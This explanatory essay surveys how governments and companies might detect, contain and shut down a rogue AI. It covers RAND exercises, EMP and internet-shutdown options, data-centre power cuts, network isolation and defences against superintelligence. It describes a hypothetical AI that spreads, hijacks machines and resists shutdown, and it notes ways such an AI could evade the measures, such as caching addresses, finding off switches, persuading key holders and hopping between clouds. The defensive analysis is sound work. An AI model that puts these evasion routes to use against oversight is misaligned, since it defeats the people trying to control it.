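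The players disagreed about how to respond because the right response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation with China, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. These responses conflicted, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

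The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. But a government that waited to identify the attacker before doing anything else could lose a lot of time. In the Hugging Face break-in, a week passed between the company locking out the intruder and OpenAI realising that the agents were its own.

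The players repeatedly raised three needs. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI and its attacks quickly, which would probably require help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. They wanted infrastructure that could survive the attack, with backup systems and secure communications. They also wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding the affected machines and shutting them down.

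The shutdown plan was the most difficult of these. Players in all four exercises wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines without switching off everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies own most of the machines, and foreign companies made many of them. Some players wanted physical off switches, since a software switch might not work on a machine that an AI already controlled. In two exercises, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. RAND's paper on hijacked robots proposes a similar switch, with the same risk that somebody else learns to use it.

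They also disagreed about whether to ask the public for help. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that people might smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

### What the exercise can and cannot prove

The exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. Past cyber operations give some reason to doubt that one is likely. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this.

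The exercise also cannot show which response would have worked. RAND had prepared the second turn in advance, so the agents spread whatever the players did in the first. A group that isolated every suspect data centre on the first day would have received much the same news a week later as a group that did nothing. The players' wish for a particular capability is also weak evidence that it would help. Smith and colleagues plan further exercises in which players have some of these capabilities, which should be more informative.

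The exercise does show fairly well which questions officials would ask and could not answer. Four groups with quite different members ran into the same problem of attribution and the same lack of a shutdown plan. Some of the players had held senior posts in the departments that would have to respond, so their belief that no such plan existed deserves some weight, and a government could check it easily enough.

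### Electromagnetic pulse

By the second turn, some players were considering drastic measures, including electromagnetic pulse weapons. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines this idea and two other last resorts. He chose options that could affect the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own. He assumes the AI is spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe.

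A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, and longer wires pick up a higher voltage. At the pulse's maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, even a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components.

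The equipment people would most want to destroy is probably among the best protected. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse about tenfold, so the same centimetre of wire would pick up only 50 volts. Many data centres look a lot like this. Modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much. Vermeer thinks nobody could find out how much damage a pulse would do without causing one.

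The number of explosions is another problem. One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million:

8,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 80 explosions

Vermeer's own estimate is 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them.

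The pulses would be more likely to damage the power grid. Data centres would then stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel, but hospitals and water companies would lose power too. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for this option to succeed are extremely unlikely to hold, and that if people know where the AI is running, cutting the power there would be better.

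Bombing data centres would have a similar problem of scale. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

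The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange routing information, which shows the addresses each network can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

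One option is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the DNS, the internet's address directory. This is probably the easiest option to organise, because only twelve organisations run the servers. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The shutdown would take effect slowly because many other computers keep copies of the directory, but most lookups would fail after about a day. The AWS outage showed how badly ordinary software fails when a single entry disappears. An AI could avoid this by keeping a list of the numerical addresses it needed.

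**Cables and exchanges.** Internet networks connect at over 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and large technology companies' private cables would still carry some traffic, so the AI's copies could probably still communicate, though more slowly.

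Even a complete internet shutdown would not delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. Until they did, an AI that could not reach its bank accounts, hired workers or other copies would be much less able to cause harm. But the shutdown would also stop everyone else's payments and disrupt hospitals, transport and the armed forces. In the AWS outage, one region of one company had problems for a day, and most affected services were back by the afternoon. An internet shutdown might have to last until people had searched every large computer in the world.

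### Sending other AI systems after it

Vermeer thinks specialised AI may be the most promising of his three options, though also the most speculative. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI could otherwise use. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both would have to break into other people's computers and survive there, which is what makes a rogue AI dangerous. They may lose to an unrestricted opponent if their makers restrict them heavily, but giving them more freedom may leave the world with two rogue AIs. An emergency off switch would help afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it.

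A simple precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003. It removed another worm, Blaster, from people's computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both worms had exploited. But Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

Defenders might have a large advantage in computing power, because a hunter/killer AI could run in whole data centres with their owners' permission, while the rogue AI would be limited to computers it could steal or rent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 3,000 times as many chips as a million dollars would rent for a month. The advantage would shrink as the rogue AI spread, which is a reason to have the hunter/killer AI ready beforehand. Defenders would gain little from it against an AI that had already taken over a leading developer's data centres.

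Vermeer suggests combining the three options, but doubts that even this would be enough. His paper is sometimes more pessimistic than its evidence requires, because he asks what one country could do everywhere at short notice, which rules out most of what people would try first.

### Cutting the power and separating networks

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they do not have global reach, but he expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy.

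A data centre has batteries and generators, so to switch it off, somebody inside has to turn off the backup power after the grid is disconnected. This is quick if the owner cooperates. How much it disrupts other users depends on how precisely people know where the AI is. If an AI were renting 555 chips in a data centre with 100,000 others, cutting all power to the building would switch off about 180 other chips for each one the AI was using, while switching off only the AI's servers would affect hardly anyone else.

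Local shutdowns could also add up to a much wider one, because a leading AI model can run only on servers full of expensive chips, and five companies own most of these. If the companies had agreed on a procedure beforehand, they could search their data centres simultaneously. Vermeer similarly says that planning with partners would allow rapid local and national responses instead of one destructive global one. But even a coordinated search might be slow, since OpenAI took nine days to search its own systems after the Hugging Face break-in.

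The alternative is to leave the AI running for now and disconnect whatever it might attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify in May 2026 to apply this idea to foreign hackers rather than AI, but the defences are largely the same. CISA wants operators of power, water and similar services to be able to disconnect their industrial equipment from other networks and keep working for "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains that operators should plan on the basis that the internet and their suppliers may be unreliable and that intruders may already have some access.

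Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners gives an example of how an electricity company might disconnect in stages:

1. Stop employees from reaching the industrial equipment from home.
2. Stop them from reaching it remotely from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all links between the industrial equipment and the office network.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' industrial equipment.
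5. Isolate the most important equipment completely.

The company can stop at an early stage if the threat does not get worse, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive. The more complete stages depend on work done years earlier. Industrial equipment often shares switches, storage or login systems with the office network, and may even set its clocks from it. If so, cutting the link can stop the equipment it was supposed to protect. The guide therefore recommends separate hardware, tests that isolate all the vital systems at the same time, and a paper copy of the plan. According to the guide, separation by software settings is only minimally effective.

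Isolation has drawbacks too. The equipment stops receiving security updates, outside experts can't monitor it, and staff have to carry files in on USB sticks that may be infected. A service spread over a large area may be unable to disconnect completely, because its sites need to communicate.

Isolating the equipment would limit what an AI could do even if it had already got in. Industrial controllers, like the small computers on Ukraine's drones, cannot run a leading AI model, so once the connection was gone, the AI could no longer watch what happened and change its plans. It could leave behind a program with fixed instructions, but the plant's engineers would have a much better chance of stopping that.

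### Working without the connection

Disconnecting a power company is only practical if it can keep supplying electricity afterwards. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled several power networks. The power companies restored service within hours by sending workers to the substations to operate the switches by hand.

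This worked because the switches could be worked by hand and the companies had people who knew how to do it. CISA asks operators to practise switching to manual control in case isolation fails, but a company that automates a control room to save wages will have fewer people to practise with. Some infrastructure cannot be run manually at all. Nobody can do a data centre's calculations by hand, and a chip plant could not move its wafers without software.

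Even a simple way to control a device locally can make disconnection much less disruptive. After the AWS outage, Eight Sleep added a way to control its beds over Bluetooth when its servers are unreachable. The equivalent for a water pump would be a control panel on the pump.

People also need a way to communicate. In one of RAND's exercises, players pointed out that an AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have got into much of the world's telecommunications, so they could not trust ordinary calls and messages. Even without an attacker, the AWS outage would have left a team that planned to coordinate over Signal without it for hours, and AWS's own support system wrongly blocked customers from reporting faults for nearly three hours. Radios, satellite phones and printed contact lists are cheap compared with most measures in this area. Satellite phones still depend on an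 operator's network, so it makes sense to have more than one method.

Using several suppliers is more expensive, and it does not help much if they all rely on the same other company. InfoQ reports that the outage started a debate about spreading services over several AWS regions or leaving the public cloud. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, but some people could not sign in to AWS's control panel even for working regions, because part of the login system depended on Virginia.

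Having several cloud providers also makes an AI harder to switch off. An AI with accounts at more than one could move between them, and the authorities would have to contact more companies to find it. But if a hospital can move its work to another provider within minutes, the first provider can cut the power with less hesitation. This benefit probably outweighs the drawback, because a government that fears the side effects of a shutdown may delay it until it is too late.

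Companies are unlikely to pay for all this just to guard against a rogue AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives them a reason to have backups even if every AI stays under human control. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems where many parts interact and there is little time to correct mistakes. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents should make such accidents more common. A company or country that recovers quickly would keep more of the benefits of AI, and might overtake a rival that adopted AI sooner.

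### Whether defences would work against a much more capable AI

These measures might stop an AI about as capable as today's best models, but it is much less clear whether they would stop one far more intelligent than any human.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. In their example, an AI tries to read a message between two people. As the AI becomes more capable, the two people add protection by keeping their secret key offline, blocking radio signals, using stronger encryption, and finally switching to a one-time pad. The pad is a random key as long as the message, and they destroy it after one use. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so the AI cannot work out which is right, however intelligent it is.

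The AI could still persuade somebody to give it the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to agree before anyone can use the key. If an AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. The real chance would be higher, because one forged order from their boss might convince all of them. But each attempt gives somebody an opportunity to report it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim only that enough imperfect defences could slow an AI down and make it easier to detect.

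*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of these defences. For example, the Stuxnet program damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges although their control systems were not connected to the internet. The reply also points out that there is a lot to protect, including weapons, food, water and self-driving cars, and that nobody can prepare a defence against a weapon based on science that only the AI understands.

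Stuxnet is a good argument against relying on isolation alone, but it also supports part of the RAND case. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and probably years of work to damage one type of machine. If every water company were that hard to attack, an AI would need much longer to cause a national crisis. A superintelligence might do the same work in days, but nobody knows how much of the attackers' time went into thinking and how much into getting the program into the building.

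The objection about time is harder to answer. Separating industrial networks takes years, but a fast takeoff might last only days or weeks, and defences unfinished by then would be of little use. This is a reason to start early, and the reply agrees that the effort is worthwhile. According to the reply, good defences would also protect against deliberate misuse of AI by criminals or hostile governments, including misuse of modified open models, which safety work inside the leading companies cannot guard against.

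Extra time helps only if people decide to act in it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells operators to define in advance what would trigger each stage of disconnection. In contrast, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.
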